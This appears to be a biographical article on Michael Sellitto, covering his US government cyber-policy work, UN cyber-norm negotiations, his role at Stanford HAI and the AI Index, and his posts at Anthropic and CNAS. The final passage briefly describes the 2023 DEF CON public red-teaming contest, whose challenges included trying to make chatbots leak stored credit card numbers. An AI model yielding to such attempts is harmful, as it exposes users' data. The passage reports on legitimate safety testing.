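# Michael Sellitto: career from US cybersecurity policy to international policy at Anthropic

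## Counterterrorism and cyber policy at the State Department and the White House, to 2018

Michael Sellitto works on policy at Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models. His latest recorded title is Head of International Policy. He previously helped set up Stanford University's institute for artificial intelligence. Before that, he worked on counterterrorism and cybersecurity for the US government, first at the State Department and then the White House.

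Almost everything public about Sellitto's government career comes from short biographies on the websites of organisations he has worked with or spoken for. The fullest is *Michael Sellitto* from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and security. According to CNAS, he has a master's degree in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School and a bachelor's degree from the Stern School of Business at New York University. His current title comes from the Milken Institute's *Michael Sellitto*. The institute, a think tank that runs large conferences, says that speakers supply their own biographies and that it does not verify them.

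### At the State Department

Sellitto worked in the State Department's Bureau of Counterterrorism and in the office of the Deputy Secretary of State. The Milken Institute lists his job at the bureau without dates or duties, and CNAS does not mention it.

The record is better for Sellitto's time in the Deputy Secretary's office, where he was special assistant to William J. Burns and then to Antony Blinken. Blinken became Deputy Secretary in 2015, according to the Fulbright Program's *A Message from the U.S. Secretary of State*. Sellitto moved to the White House that year, so he worked under Blinken for less than a year.

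A special assistant in this office advises on a fixed set of policy subjects. The Atlantic Council's *Julia Groeblacher* describes a later example: Groeblacher advised Deputy Secretary Wendy Sherman on the Middle East, counterterrorism, cybersecurity, emerging technologies and space. Sellitto's portfolio similarly combined one region with some worldwide topics. According to CNAS, it covered political, energy, security and trade issues in South and Central Asia, as well as global cyber policy and counterterrorism strategy.

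Counterterrorism and cyber policy overlapped in the State Department's work at the time. In 2015 the department sponsored workshops on online radicalisation in India and Malaysia, according to its report to Congress, *Department of State International Cyberspace Policy Strategy* (2016). It also held regular talks with India on cyber policy. In May 2014 US prosecutors indicted five members of the Chinese military for commercial espionage, and China responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues. Later that year hackers attacked Sony Pictures, and the department responded partly through diplomatic channels. A Deputy Secretary's adviser on cyber policy would have had to follow all of these events, though no document shows what Sellitto advised on them.

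### The National Security Council staff

From 2015 to 2018, Sellitto was Director for Cybersecurity Policy on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC). Congress created the council in 1947 to integrate domestic, foreign and military policy and to help departments work together, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council*. The council consists of the president, the vice president and a few cabinet secretaries. Most of the work happens in lower-level committees, where department officials try to settle disagreements before they reach the president. The staff coordinates that process under the National Security Advisor, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at the Harvard Kennedy School.

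Congress capped the number of National Security Council staff working on policy at 200 in the defence act for fiscal year 2017, according to the Office of Senator Ron Johnson's *Background on the National Security Council and the President's recent moves* (2017). Some staff are political appointees, and others are "detailees", civil servants or officers on temporary loan from their own agencies. Sellitto came from the State Department and kept his post through a change of party in the White House, which would fit a detailee, but his biographies do not show whether he was one.

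Despite the title, a director on the NSC staff is a working-level official who runs a share of a portfolio and ranks below a senior director. Alexei Bulazel, who was Director for Cyber Policy in 2020 and 2021, later returned to the higher post of Senior Director for Cyber, according to HSToday's *Alexei Bulazel Rejoins National Security Council in Senior Cyber Role*. A director can still have a good deal of influence over policy. Robert Knake, who from 2011 to 2015 held the same title as Sellitto, was responsible for developing the president's policy on cybersecurity, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Robert Knake*. The dates would fit a handover from Knake to Sellitto, but they do not prove one, because the NSC staff can have several cyber directors at once.

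Michael Daniel, the cybersecurity coordinator, was the top cyber official in the White House under President Obama, and Samir Jain was Senior Director for Cyber Policy in 2016. Under President Trump, Rob Joyce became coordinator in March 2017 and Joshua Steinman became senior director for cyber. All four ranked above Sellitto, but his direct supervisor under either president is not on record.

Trump issued a memorandum on the council's organisation eight days after taking office and a second on 4 April 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's edition of that month. Much of the work of a director with an international portfolio continued, however. The State Department kept the same negotiator at the United Nations, and she defended the same legal position. The dialogue on cybercrime that Obama and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed in 2015 was also due to continue, according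 to Nextgov's *US-China Cyber Dialogue to Continue Under Trump* (2016).

### The framework for strategic stability in cyberspace

According to CNAS, Sellitto led international engagement on cybersecurity policy at the White House, promoted "a framework for strategic stability in cyberspace" to other countries, and worked on the digital economy and internet governance.

The last of these covered some practical disputes. US diplomats opposed data localisation laws, which force companies to keep data inside a country. They also defended what they called the multistakeholder model, in which governments share the running of the internet with companies, engineers and civil society. China and Russia wanted governments to have much more control.

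The Obama administration had set out the framework in its 2011 *International Strategy for Cyberspace*, before Sellitto took the job, so his task was to win support for an existing policy. The framework has three parts, and the State Department described its aim as a situation in which states gain from cooperating and have little incentive to disrupt or attack one another.

The United States holds that existing international law, including the United Nations Charter, governs what states do online as it does elsewhere. The law of armed conflict, which protects civilians in war, also applies to cyber operations in wartime.

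Most hostile activity online falls well short of war, and the law on it is less settled. The United States therefore proposed voluntary norms for peacetime, such as not attacking one another's critical infrastructure. A state that breaks such a norm does not automatically break the law. The State Department hoped that a growing group of states would commit to the norms and act together against those that ignored them.

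Confidence-building measures, which Sellitto later helped apply to AI, are practical steps that make one state less likely to misread another. Governments had long used them with conventional and nuclear forces, but cyber capabilities pose a special difficulty because nobody can see or count another state's hacking tools the way inspectors can count missiles. The State Department distinguished three kinds: transparency measures, such as publishing a military doctrine; cooperative measures, such as joint work on a particular incident; and stability measures, in which a state promises to refrain from some activity.

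By early 2016 the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which include Russia, had agreed on two sets of these measures. Russia and the United States had also agreed on a bilateral set, the first of its kind. The United States had by then suspended its cyber dialogue with Russia over Ukraine, which showed the limits of such arrangements.

### The 2015 agreement at the United Nations

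The United States sought agreement on the framework mainly through the UN Group of Governmental Experts. The UN convened a series of these groups from 2004. Each had a limited membership and worked by consensus, so any member could block a report. The fourth group, which included experts from 20 states, among them China, Russia and the United States, finished in June 2015. Its conclusions appear in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015).

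The experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Three of them show the kind of conduct at issue:

- A state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, contrary to its obligations under international law.
- A state should not harm another state's authorised computer emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with attacks, or use its own teams for malicious activity abroad.
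- A state should respond to appropriate requests for help from another state whose critical infrastructure is under attack.

Emergency teams are somewhat like medics, because an attack on them makes every other attack harder to contain. The ban on misusing them matters for the same reason, since other countries will share information with a team only if they trust it.

The group also recommended confidence-building measures. States should name contact points for serious incidents and compile a directory of them, set up ways to consult one another, and share their views on which infrastructure they regard as critical. A directory lets a government that sees an attack coming from a foreign network ask the other country about it before deciding how to respond. The experts also cautioned that, legally, an attack's origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

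The report was a partial success for US diplomacy. Washington got its preferred norms on critical infrastructure into the text, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* noted, but much of the rest repeated the previous report, from 2013. All UN members later endorsed the norms in a General Assembly resolution, according to Weaver's *Submission of Australia’s independent expert* (2020).

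The group's members agreed less about the law than US officials suggested. The State Department told Congress that the group had affirmed the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but the experts had avoided naming that article. They noted an "inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law" and recalled that the Charter applies in its entirety. According to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), this was a compromise between Western states that wanted an explicit reference to self-defence and others that refused one. The group also left out the term "international humanitarian law", another name for the law of armed conflict, and listed only some of its principles.

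The US expert in the group was Michele Markoff, the State Department's deputy coordinator for cyber issues. Sellitto is not on the list of members. He joined the NSC staff the same year the group finished, but it is not known which came first.

### Why the 2017 round failed

A fifth group, expanded to 25 states, met from August 2016 to June 2017, entirely during Sellitto's time at the White House. It was supposed to say more about how international law applies, which meant reopening questions that the 2015 compromise had left unresolved. It ended without a consensus report.

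The dispute was over paragraph 34 of the draft, according to the European Society of International Law. That paragraph dealt with self-defence, international humanitarian law and countermeasures. Countermeasures are normally illegal acts that a state may take to make another state stop acting illegally. A typical example would be breaking into the network that another government is using to run an unlawful operation.

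Markoff wanted the group to state clearly that all three bodies of law apply. In her statement on the last day, *Explanation of Position* (Markoff, 2017), she argued that clear law makes conflict less likely because states then know how others may respond to an attack. She concluded that the states holding out believed they were free to act in cyberspace "with no limits or constraints on their actions".

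Cuba and, reportedly, Russia and China objected to the draft, but only Cuba published its reasons. Its representative argued that the draft equated malicious use of computers with an armed attack, which would open the way to military retaliation, and that applying the law of war to cyberspace would legitimise war there. Cuba also preferred multilateral settlement of disputes to states acting alone. A year earlier, the State Department had reported to Congress that China would not endorse applying the law of armed conflict online because it thought this would legitimise cyber tools as weapons.

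Just Security published a legal rebuttal. Very few cyber operations would ever be serious enough to count as an armed attack, so recognising self-defence does not make every intrusion a cause for war. The law of armed conflict limits how states fight whether or not the war is lawful, and applying it does not imply approval of the fighting. States could in principle agree on special rules for cyberspace that exclude countermeasures, but the objectors had not argued that such rules exist.

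The rebuttal is legally persuasive, but the practical worry behind the objections remains. A right to hit back is most useful to states that can identify their attackers, and the same analysis acknowledged that countries such as Cuba often cannot.

According to The Cipher Brief, the chair, Karsten Geier of the German foreign ministry, kept the process open and circulated a revised text in July, but the effort failed. The 2015 norms remained in place, and Markoff herself said the group had made progress on norms and confidence-building measures. A later group reached consensus in May 2021 (United Nations, 2021).

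### Bilateral talks, and what is known of Sellitto's part in them

While the UN process stalled, the United States also worked with individual countries. The most specific claim in Sellitto's biographies is that he "led international negotiations to develop cybersecurity partnerships". It appears in *Michael Sellitto*, a profile from his Stanford years on the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The profile names no country or agreement, and the CNAS biography omits the claim.

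Web searches turn up no government document that names him in such talks, perhaps because published accounts of individual meetings tend to name only the most senior people. Samir Jain led the American side at the fifth US-India cyber dialogue in 2016, and Christopher Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, co-hosted it, according to the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2016). Painter also led the US delegation to talks with France that September. *France-U.S. Cyber Bilateral Meeting* (2016), the joint account of those talks, includes NSC staff among the participants without naming them.

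The claim is plausible for someone in his post, because a director could easily have prepared such meetings, drafted the texts and led lower-level sessions without appearing in any public account. But it rests on his own biographies, and there is no basis for crediting him with a particular agreement.

The same goes for the best-known bilateral deal of the period, in which China promised in September 2015 not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' benefit. The security firm FireEye saw a drastic fall in Chinese hacking of US companies around that time, Nextgov reported, but the promise may not have caused it. In December 2016, Obama's National Security Advisor, Susan Rice, was still pressing a senior Chinese official to adhere fully to the commitments, according to the White House (2016).

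Sellitto left the NSC staff in 2018, but the month and the reason are not public. That May, under a new National Security Advisor, John Bolton, the White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator. An aide to Bolton wrote that lower-level officials had already made cybersecurity a "core function" of the national security team, according to Security Magazine's *White House Eliminates Security Council Cyber Adviser Role* (2018). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, replied that he could not see how removing the top cyber official made the country safer.

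## Founding deputy director of Stanford's AI institute

After leaving the White House, Sellitto became the founding Deputy Director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). He stayed until June 2022, when he joined Anthropic. This period is better documented than his government career because HAI publishes annual reports and he co-wrote two editions of its yearly statistical report on AI.

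### What HAI was for

Stanford set up HAI to advance "research, education, policy, and practice to improve the human condition", as HIT Consultant, a health technology news site, reported at the time. John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former Stanford provost, led it with Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had directed the Stanford AI Lab. Li argued that good decisions about AI would need business leaders, teachers, policymakers and journalists who understood the technology, as well as engineers. The institute therefore drew its faculty from all seven Stanford schools, including law and medicine.

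HAI's research had three themes: the effects of AI on people and institutions, tools that extend what people can do, and new techniques to overcome the limits of existing AI systems. It also planned to bring in fellows, hold meetings of professionals and work closely with companies.

The institute formally launched in March 2019 with a symposium whose speakers included Bill Gates, California Governor Gavin Newsom and Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind. By then it had more than 200 participating faculty and had supported about 55 research teams. Work had started the year before, since Stanford HAI's first annual report, the *2020 Annual Report* (2021), lists $1.2 million in research grants for 2018.

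Policy was a small part of the budget at first. The same report shows spending of $9.8 million, of which about $153,000, or 2%, went to policy programmes and sharing research. Another 20% went to partnerships, communications and engagement, which may have included some work with governments.

### When he started and what the job involved

Sellitto's start date at HAI is not on record. He left the NSC staff in 2018, and his CNAS biography calls him HAI's first staff member, so he probably arrived between then and the institute's March 2019 launch. "First staff member" presumably means the first employee who was not a professor, since Etchemendy and Li led the institute. That description fits his title of founding deputy director but appears only in the CNAS biography.

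His departure is better documented. Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023), which covers September 2021 to August 2022, lists him as Deputy Director "through June 2022".

The clearest description of the post dates from November 2023, after Sellitto had left, when Stanford HAI (2023) announced that a new deputy director would oversee research, education, policy, corporate programmes and administration. This suggests a general management job in which policy was one of several responsibilities, though Sellitto's duties may have been different when the institute was younger.

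CNAS also credits Sellitto with an "instrumental" part in designing and carrying out HAI's strategic plans. HAI's own reports support the claim that he helped carry them out. According to Stanford HAI's *2020–2021 Annual Report* (2022), he led the institute while it more than doubled in size during the pandemic. HAI does not define "size", which could mean staff, budget or activity. But the number of Stanford faculty with HAI funding rose by about three-quarters in one year, from 108 in the 2020–21 academic year to 188 in the next, so a doubling over the whole pandemic is believable.

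It is harder to tell how much of the strategy was his. Etchemendy and Li ran the institute, and professors serving as associate directors helped them set its direction. HAI also printed the same description of Sellitto's achievements in two consecutive annual reports, so it reads more like a standard biography than an assessment of each year's work.

### HAI's work with policymakers

According to the CNAS biography, Sellitto was also instrumental in establishing HAI's "global reputation among policymakers". HAI did become well connected in government while he was there. In May 2021 it held a multi-day policy course with the European University Institute and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. There, 28 current and former senior policymakers from Europe and North America discussed international security, regulation and the economics of AI. HAI also briefed members of the Congressional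 Artificial Intelligence Caucus that academic year.

In the following academic year HAI dealt with more than 30 federal agencies, congressional offices and foreign governments or delegations. Its visitors included Senator Mark Warner, eight members of the European Parliament and Rishi Sunak, then the British finance minister. In Washington, Stanford professors briefed the NSC, the State Department and the CIA, among others. Sellitto had worked at the NSC and the State Department, and his contacts there may have helped.

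HAI's most ambitious policy idea was a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics and other researchers access to expensive computing power and government data. HAI says on its *About* page that it proposed the resource in 2019. Congress authorised a task force on the idea in January 2021, and Li became a member.

However, none of HAI's accounts of these programmes names Sellitto, and they more often credit two colleagues. Daniel Ho, a law professor, became an associate director in December 2019, focusing particularly on relations with policymakers and governments, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Welcomes New Associate Directors* (2019). Russell Wald ran the policy staff, which organised the Washington briefings. Both also co-wrote the 2021 blueprint for the national research resource.

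HAI's best-known programme for policymakers, an AI boot camp for congressional staff, first ran in August 2022, two months after Sellitto left. HAI credits Wald with creating it. In The Stanford Daily's *At five years old, Institute for Human-Centered AI looks to the future* (2024), HAI co-founder James Landay singled out the institute's work with congressional staff as a success.

As deputy director, Sellitto may well have hired people, found money or made introductions for these programmes. The public record is better evidence for the claim about HAI's reputation than for his part in building it.

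### The OECD expert group

Both HAI annual reports describe Sellitto as co-chair of an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) expert working group on how countries carry out national AI policy. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, is the only policy body in which HAI names a role for him.

The OECD had adopted a set of AI principles, which include five recommendations to governments. It then created an informal network of experts to help with its AI work, and the network first met in early 2020, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024). One of its groups dealt with national AI policies, and this is almost certainly the one Sellitto co-chaired. It operated from February 2020 to March 2022, according to *About AIGO*, an OECD page on the group's successor. In June 2021 the group published a report on how countries were putting the five recommendations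 into practice.

Like the cyber norms Sellitto worked on at the White House, the OECD principles are not legally binding, so their effect depends on whether governments choose to follow them. A report comparing what countries have done is one of the few ways to encourage that.

The OECD's website confirms that Sellitto belonged to its expert community, but his profile there does not mention him as a co-chair. In early 2022 the OECD turned the expert group into an official working party. HAI's report for that year still described him as co-chairing the expert group, probably because the text came from the year before.

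### The AI Index

Sellitto's main documented output at Stanford is the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on AI research, technical performance, investment, education, ethics and policy. It began in 2017, before HAI existed, as an offshoot of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI. HAI publishes the index, which is, by its own description, an independent initiative at the institute.

Sellitto co-authored *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra et al., 2021) and *The AI Index 2022 Annual Report* (Zhang, Maslej et al., 2022), the fourth and fifth editions, which have 13 authors each. He also sat on the steering committee for both.

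In both years, the author list includes every member of the steering committee as well as the staff who produced the report, so the list gives little indication of who wrote what. The OECD website lists all seven chapters of the 2021 edition under Sellitto's name only because he was an author of the whole report.

The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* has better evidence of Sellitto's role. Its acknowledgements list the people who contributed data, analysis, advice or commentary to each chapter. Sellitto is listed only under the chapter on AI policy and governance, as one of twelve contributors. That fits his background, and it makes the policy chapters the best guide to his part in the index.

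The policy chapter of the 2021 edition tried to measure how much attention governments were paying to AI. Its authors compared national strategies, described international bodies such as the OECD's expert network, and counted spending, legislation and mentions of AI in parliaments and central banks. Among the findings were these:

- Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and more than 30 other countries and regions had followed by December 2020.
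- In the US Congress that sat from January 2019 to January 2021, 173 pieces of legislation dealt with AI or at least contained language about it.
- US federal agencies spent $1.8 billion on unclassified AI contracts in the 2020 fiscal year, about six times as much as in 2015. This was still only about a quarter of one per cent of all federal contract spending.

The spending and legislative figures depend on keyword searches, which can mislead. The contract total came from Bloomberg Government, a data company, which added up every contract whose title or description contained at least one of more than 100 AI terms. The authors warned that companies bidding for contracts may use such terms to describe projects that have little to do with AI.

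A count of programmes that mentioned AI put the Department of Defense's 2021 request for AI research at $5.0 billion, while the department's own accounting put it at $841 million. Much of the gap depends on what counts as part of an AI system. If a drone programme uses some AI, a keyword search may count the cost of the drones as well as the software. Zhang, Mishra and colleagues printed both numbers and explained the difference, which was useful to readers who might otherwise have quoted the larger one. The figures are a more reliable sign of growing interest than of how much governments were spending.

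The study also sorted policy papers from 42 US organisations by subject. Innovation, international affairs and security, and industry regulation were the most common main topics in 2019 and 2020. Ethics, privacy and fairness were more often side issues.

Sellitto is a named contributor to the 2022 policy chapter, which looked more closely at which proposals became law. Across 25 countries, the number of bills mentioning AI that passed rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021. Members of the US Congress proposed many more such bills than before, but only 2% became law.

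HAI promoted the 2021 edition of the index with two public events and five briefings for policymakers and industry leaders, and organised 17 events for the 2022 edition, including briefings for Canadian members of parliament. Stanford HAI says a Canadian parliamentary committee then used data from the index in its report on regulating facial recognition. Members of the European Commission consulted the index team about Europe's position in AI. These are the most concrete signs of influence from any Stanford project that bears Sellitto's name, although HAI credits them to the whole team.

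### Co-authors and the link to Anthropic

Sellitto also served on the index's committee with Jack Clark, a senior figure at his next employer, Anthropic. Clark co-directed the committee in both years with Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International. The 2021 edition lists Clark's affiliations as the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, another intergovernmental body. By March 2022 he was listed under Anthropic and the OECD, while Sellitto was still at Stanford.

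In May 2022, Clark also helped HAI's policy team start a competition for tools that check AI systems for bias and other harms, with $71,000 in prize money. Sellitto joined Anthropic the following month, but there is no public evidence that his acquaintance with Clark led to the job.

The 2021 committee also included Deep Ganguli, then at Stanford, and Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard. Neither was an author of the 2022 edition.

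### Russell Wald's appointment

HAI named Wald as Deputy Director in November 2023, about 17 months after Sellitto left. It is unclear whether anyone held the post in between. Wald had been at HAI for at least the last two years of Sellitto's tenure, and possibly most of it, first as Director of Policy and then as Managing Director for Policy and Society. He was Executive Director by the time of Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

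## Posts at Anthropic and outside affiliations, since 2022

Sellitto has had at least three titles since he joined Anthropic in June 2022. He is also a fellow at CNAS, a member of the Council on Foreign Relations and a director of the Frontier Model Forum, through which leading AI developers cooperate on safety and security.

### Titles at Anthropic

The sequence of his job titles comes from dated pages outside Anthropic. The earliest is CNAS's press release announcing his fellowship (2022), and the next is a Politico article, Chatterjee's *Hackers in Vegas take on AI* (2023). Later titles come from his speaker biographies for the Singapore Conference on AI, the Paris Peace Forum and the Milken Institute, and from his CNAS profile.

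| Date | Title | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Head of Geopolitics and Security Policy | CNAS release |
| August 2023 | Head of Geopolitics and Security Policy | Chatterjee |
| December 2023 | Head of Geopolitics and Security | Singapore Conference on AI |
| November 2024 | Head of Global Affairs | Paris Peace Forum |
| 2026 | Head of International Policy | Milken Institute, Asia Summit |
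| November 2026 | Head of Global Affairs | CNAS profile |

The word "policy" disappeared from his title in late 2023, probably as an abbreviation, because the job description stayed the same. The first real change came between December 2023 and November 2024. The Org, an online business directory, lists him as Head of Global Affairs since June 2022, which contradicts the CNAS release. The directory has probably attached a later title to his starting date.

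The two most recent sources give different titles for him. The Milken Institute says its biographies give a speaker's role at the time of the event, whereas a think tank's profile page can easily go out of date. Head of International Policy is therefore more likely to be his current title. If so, he took it after November 2024, but the exact date is not public.

### What the jobs covered

Sellitto's first job at Anthropic was to examine how AI affects "national competitiveness, international relations, and international security", according to the CNAS release. This sounds more like research and advice than lobbying. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and took two years to release a commercial model, so it had nothing on sale when he arrived.

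His later biographies list the new titles but don't describe the work. "Global affairs" usually means a company's relations with governments and the public worldwide. "International policy" sounds narrower and would normally exclude policy in the company's home country.

By 2026, other people at Anthropic were responsible for the subjects in Sellitto's original title. Thompson Paine, who joined in early 2023 to work on products and sales, is Head of Geopolitics, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Thompson Paine*. Tarun Chhabra heads national security policy, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. The two subjects overlap, and Anthropic's job advertisement *Geopolitics Analyst, Policy* places the role on the national security policy team.

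Sellitto's title probably first changed because Anthropic divided a broad early job among specialists as it grew. Chhabra's arrival does not explain the change, since Sellitto was already Head of Global Affairs in November 2024 and Chhabra coordinated technology policy on the NSC staff until 2025. Anthropic also advertised for a *Head of U.S. Federal Government Relations* in late 2025, which suggests that dealing with Congress and federal agencies was a separate job from Sellitto's.

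### Anthropic's policy organisation in 2026

Anthropic reorganised its policy work in March 2026. Jack Clark, the co-founder who had served with Sellitto on the AI Index committee, became Head of Public Benefit and began leading a new research body, the Anthropic Institute. According to Anthropic, the institute combined the teams that stress-test the company's models, study how people use AI and track AI's effects on the economy.

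Sarah Heck, previously Head of External Affairs, became Head of Public Policy. Like Sellitto, she had worked on the NSC staff, where she led policy on entrepreneurship abroad and public diplomacy. Her team handles subjects where Anthropic already has a position, including model safety and transparency, export controls, and protecting electricity customers from the costs of AI infrastructure.

The company also planned to open its first Washington office that spring and expand its policy work in other countries. It was tripling its policy team, according to The Daily Perspective's *Anthropic's Strategic Retrenchment Amid Pentagon Crisis* (2026).

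Sellitto's place in the reporting structure is not public. The announcement does not mention him, though international policy would fit in Heck's team.

Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first Chief Global Affairs Officer on 4 August 2026. The date comes from the Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuellar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026). Cuéllar had been a justice of the California Supreme Court and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. He is a senior fellow at HAI, Sellitto's former institute.

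Anthropic says Cuéllar leads its policy work, "strategic international engagement" and relations with governments worldwide. He reports to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*.

Anthropic's relations with the US government were poor at the time. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk because Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued, and the case was still in court when Cuéllar was hired. The Trump administration had also put export controls on the company's two most advanced models, then lifted them after about three weeks in return for security commitments. The controls directly affected the work of anyone handling Anthropic's policy abroad, because they showed that Washington could cut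 off foreign customers at short notice.

There is no evidence that Cuéllar replaced Sellitto, although Cuéllar's title closely resembles Sellitto's earlier one and his responsibilities include Sellitto's field. Cuéllar's post was new and more senior, and it covers domestic as well as foreign policy. Sellitto may report to him, directly or indirectly, but there is no source for this.

Jeffrey Bleich, Anthropic's general counsel, became an international special envoy that month, according to Legal Business' *Anthropic names new general counsel as current GC steps into policy role*. Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel* describes the new job as coordinating with governments in other countries. How Bleich, Cuéllar and Sellitto divide the international work is not public.

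### The Frontier Model Forum

Sellitto sits on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association that AI companies set up in 2023. In May 2024 the Forum listed Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and has a record of taking safety seriously, according to the Forum's *Membership*.

The forum works on best practices and technical standards, supports safety research, and helps companies share information with one another and with governments and academics. It focuses on severe risks, such as the use of AI to help make biological or nuclear weapons or to carry out advanced cyberattacks. Sellitto's background in cybersecurity and counterterrorism is relevant to these risks.

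The Frontier Model Forum was a founding member of an AI safety consortium that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology created, according to the announcement *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*. The forum's AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research, has given between $200,000 and $499,999 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to CSET's *Funding Policy*.

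Chris Meserole, the executive director, runs the forum under the board's oversight. The board is made up of representatives of the member companies, whose fees fund the forum, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Sellitto therefore represents Anthropic on the board and is not an independent director. The forum says it does not lobby, but the companies that fund and oversee it have an interest in which safety practices become standard. They also have technical knowledge that few outsiders can match, which is the main argument for having such a body.

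It is unclear when he joined the board. The Milken Institute's 2026 biography mentions it, but his November 2024 biography for the Paris Peace Forum does not. He may have joined between those dates, but this is weak evidence because the Paris biography is short and also leaves out the Council on Foreign Relations. His own contribution to the forum's work is not on record either.

### CNAS and the Council on Foreign Relations

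Sellitto became an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS in August 2022, two months after joining Anthropic. Adjunct fellows are outside experts who keep their main jobs elsewhere. He belongs to the Technology and National Security Program, which Martijn Rasser directed when Sellitto joined.

Little of that research appears under Sellitto's name. In November 2026 his CNAS profile showed three recent items. One was Chatterjee's article, a Politico story that quotes Sellitto but that CNAS lists as his work. Adjunct fellows can also contribute by reviewing drafts or advising colleagues, which would leave no public record.

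The Council on Foreign Relations is a US foreign policy think tank and membership organisation. Membership gives Sellitto access to a network of officials, academics and executives but is not a job. It is not known when he joined. Paine is also a life member. In March 2025 the council hosted a public interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Nothing connects Sellitto with that event.

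### Conflicts of interest

When a company official also has a think-tank title, it can be hard to tell expertise from advocacy. For example, export controls are one of Anthropic's policy priorities and also an obvious subject for a programme on technology and national security. A reader who sees only "adjunct senior fellow" may assume the official's views on them are independent.

Published criticism of CNAS has focused on its donors. In 2021, the year before Sellitto became a fellow, Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* presented a report from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. The group questioned whether CNAS was publishing work that directly promoted the interests of its funders, including defence contractors and other large companies.

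Corporate partnerships with CNAS start at $35,000 and include private briefings from its experts. Partners that give $125,000 or more can request six briefings a year and may be able to nominate an executive to the CNAS board of advisers.

CNAS's rules are meant to keep this support from affecting its research. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control over its work, takes no institutional positions and does not lobby or advocate for anyone. Donors must accept its independence in writing. It publishes their names every year and generally bans anonymous gifts, though it can make exceptions for individuals only.

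These rules, which cover who controls a publication and who paid for it, are a reasonable answer to the criticism about donors. They only partly address Sellitto's position, because they don't specify what a fellow with a corporate job should do when CNAS studies a question that affects his employer.

Anthropic does not appear to have funded CNAS between October 2023 and September 2024, the latest period for which CNAS's donor list is available, though it may have done so since. The list includes two companies that have invested in Anthropic: Amazon, which gave at least $500,000, and Google, which gave between $250,000 and $499,999. But the donors' interests differ, since Nvidia, whose chips are a main target of US export controls, also gave at least $100,000. Anthropic funds at least one other Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, according to ITIF's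 *Our Supporters*.

The two organisations became more closely tied in June 2025, when CNAS's chief executive, Richard Fontaine, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust helps choose the company's board and advises its leaders on the benefits and risks of AI. Anthropic says trustees have no financial stake in the company, so Fontaine would not profit directly from research that favoured it. But he took on a formal role in governing Anthropic while running an organisation that comments on it. This is a more serious potential conflict than Sellitto's fellowship, because a chief executive has much more influence over a think tank than an adjunct fellow does.

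The issue came up in March 2026, when CNAS's executive vice president, Paul Scharre, discussed Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon on public radio. The short summary in CNAS's *Anthropic-Pentagon Clash Spotlights the Role of AI in War* (2026) doesn't mention Fontaine's role at Anthropic or Sellitto's, though Scharre may have disclosed them on air.

CSET has faced a similar objection. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House and brought in a colleague from the centre to help write AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reported that a major investor in Anthropic had funded CSET, and that some people saw this as a conflict of interest.

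Sellitto has been open about having both jobs. CNAS named his post at Anthropic when it announced the fellowship and still lists it on his profile, and Chatterjee quoted him as an Anthropic official. Readers can therefore take his employer into account when he speaks publicly, but not for any advice he gives CNAS in private.

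## What he has said and co-written about AI security and governance

Most of Sellitto's public statements about AI date from August 2023. That month he spoke to three news outlets about a mass test of chatbots at a hacker conference, and a workshop paper he co-wrote came out. Later conference programmes list his scheduled appearances but don't record what he said.

### The DEF CON red-teaming event

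In 2023 the AI Village at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, ran a public contest in red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. The White House had announced its support in May and helped design the contest, according to Axios' *Codebook* (2023).

Nine companies supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 terminals on a closed network. The organisers assigned the models at random and hid their names. Participants chose from a list of challenges, such as extracting stored credit card numbers or finding answers that differed between languages, and earned points for each success. They also received a sheet of known hacking prompts and a copy of Wikipedia for checking facts.

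The organisers expected about 3,500 people. About 2,200 came over three days, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. That turnout was still probably a record for a public exercise of this kind.

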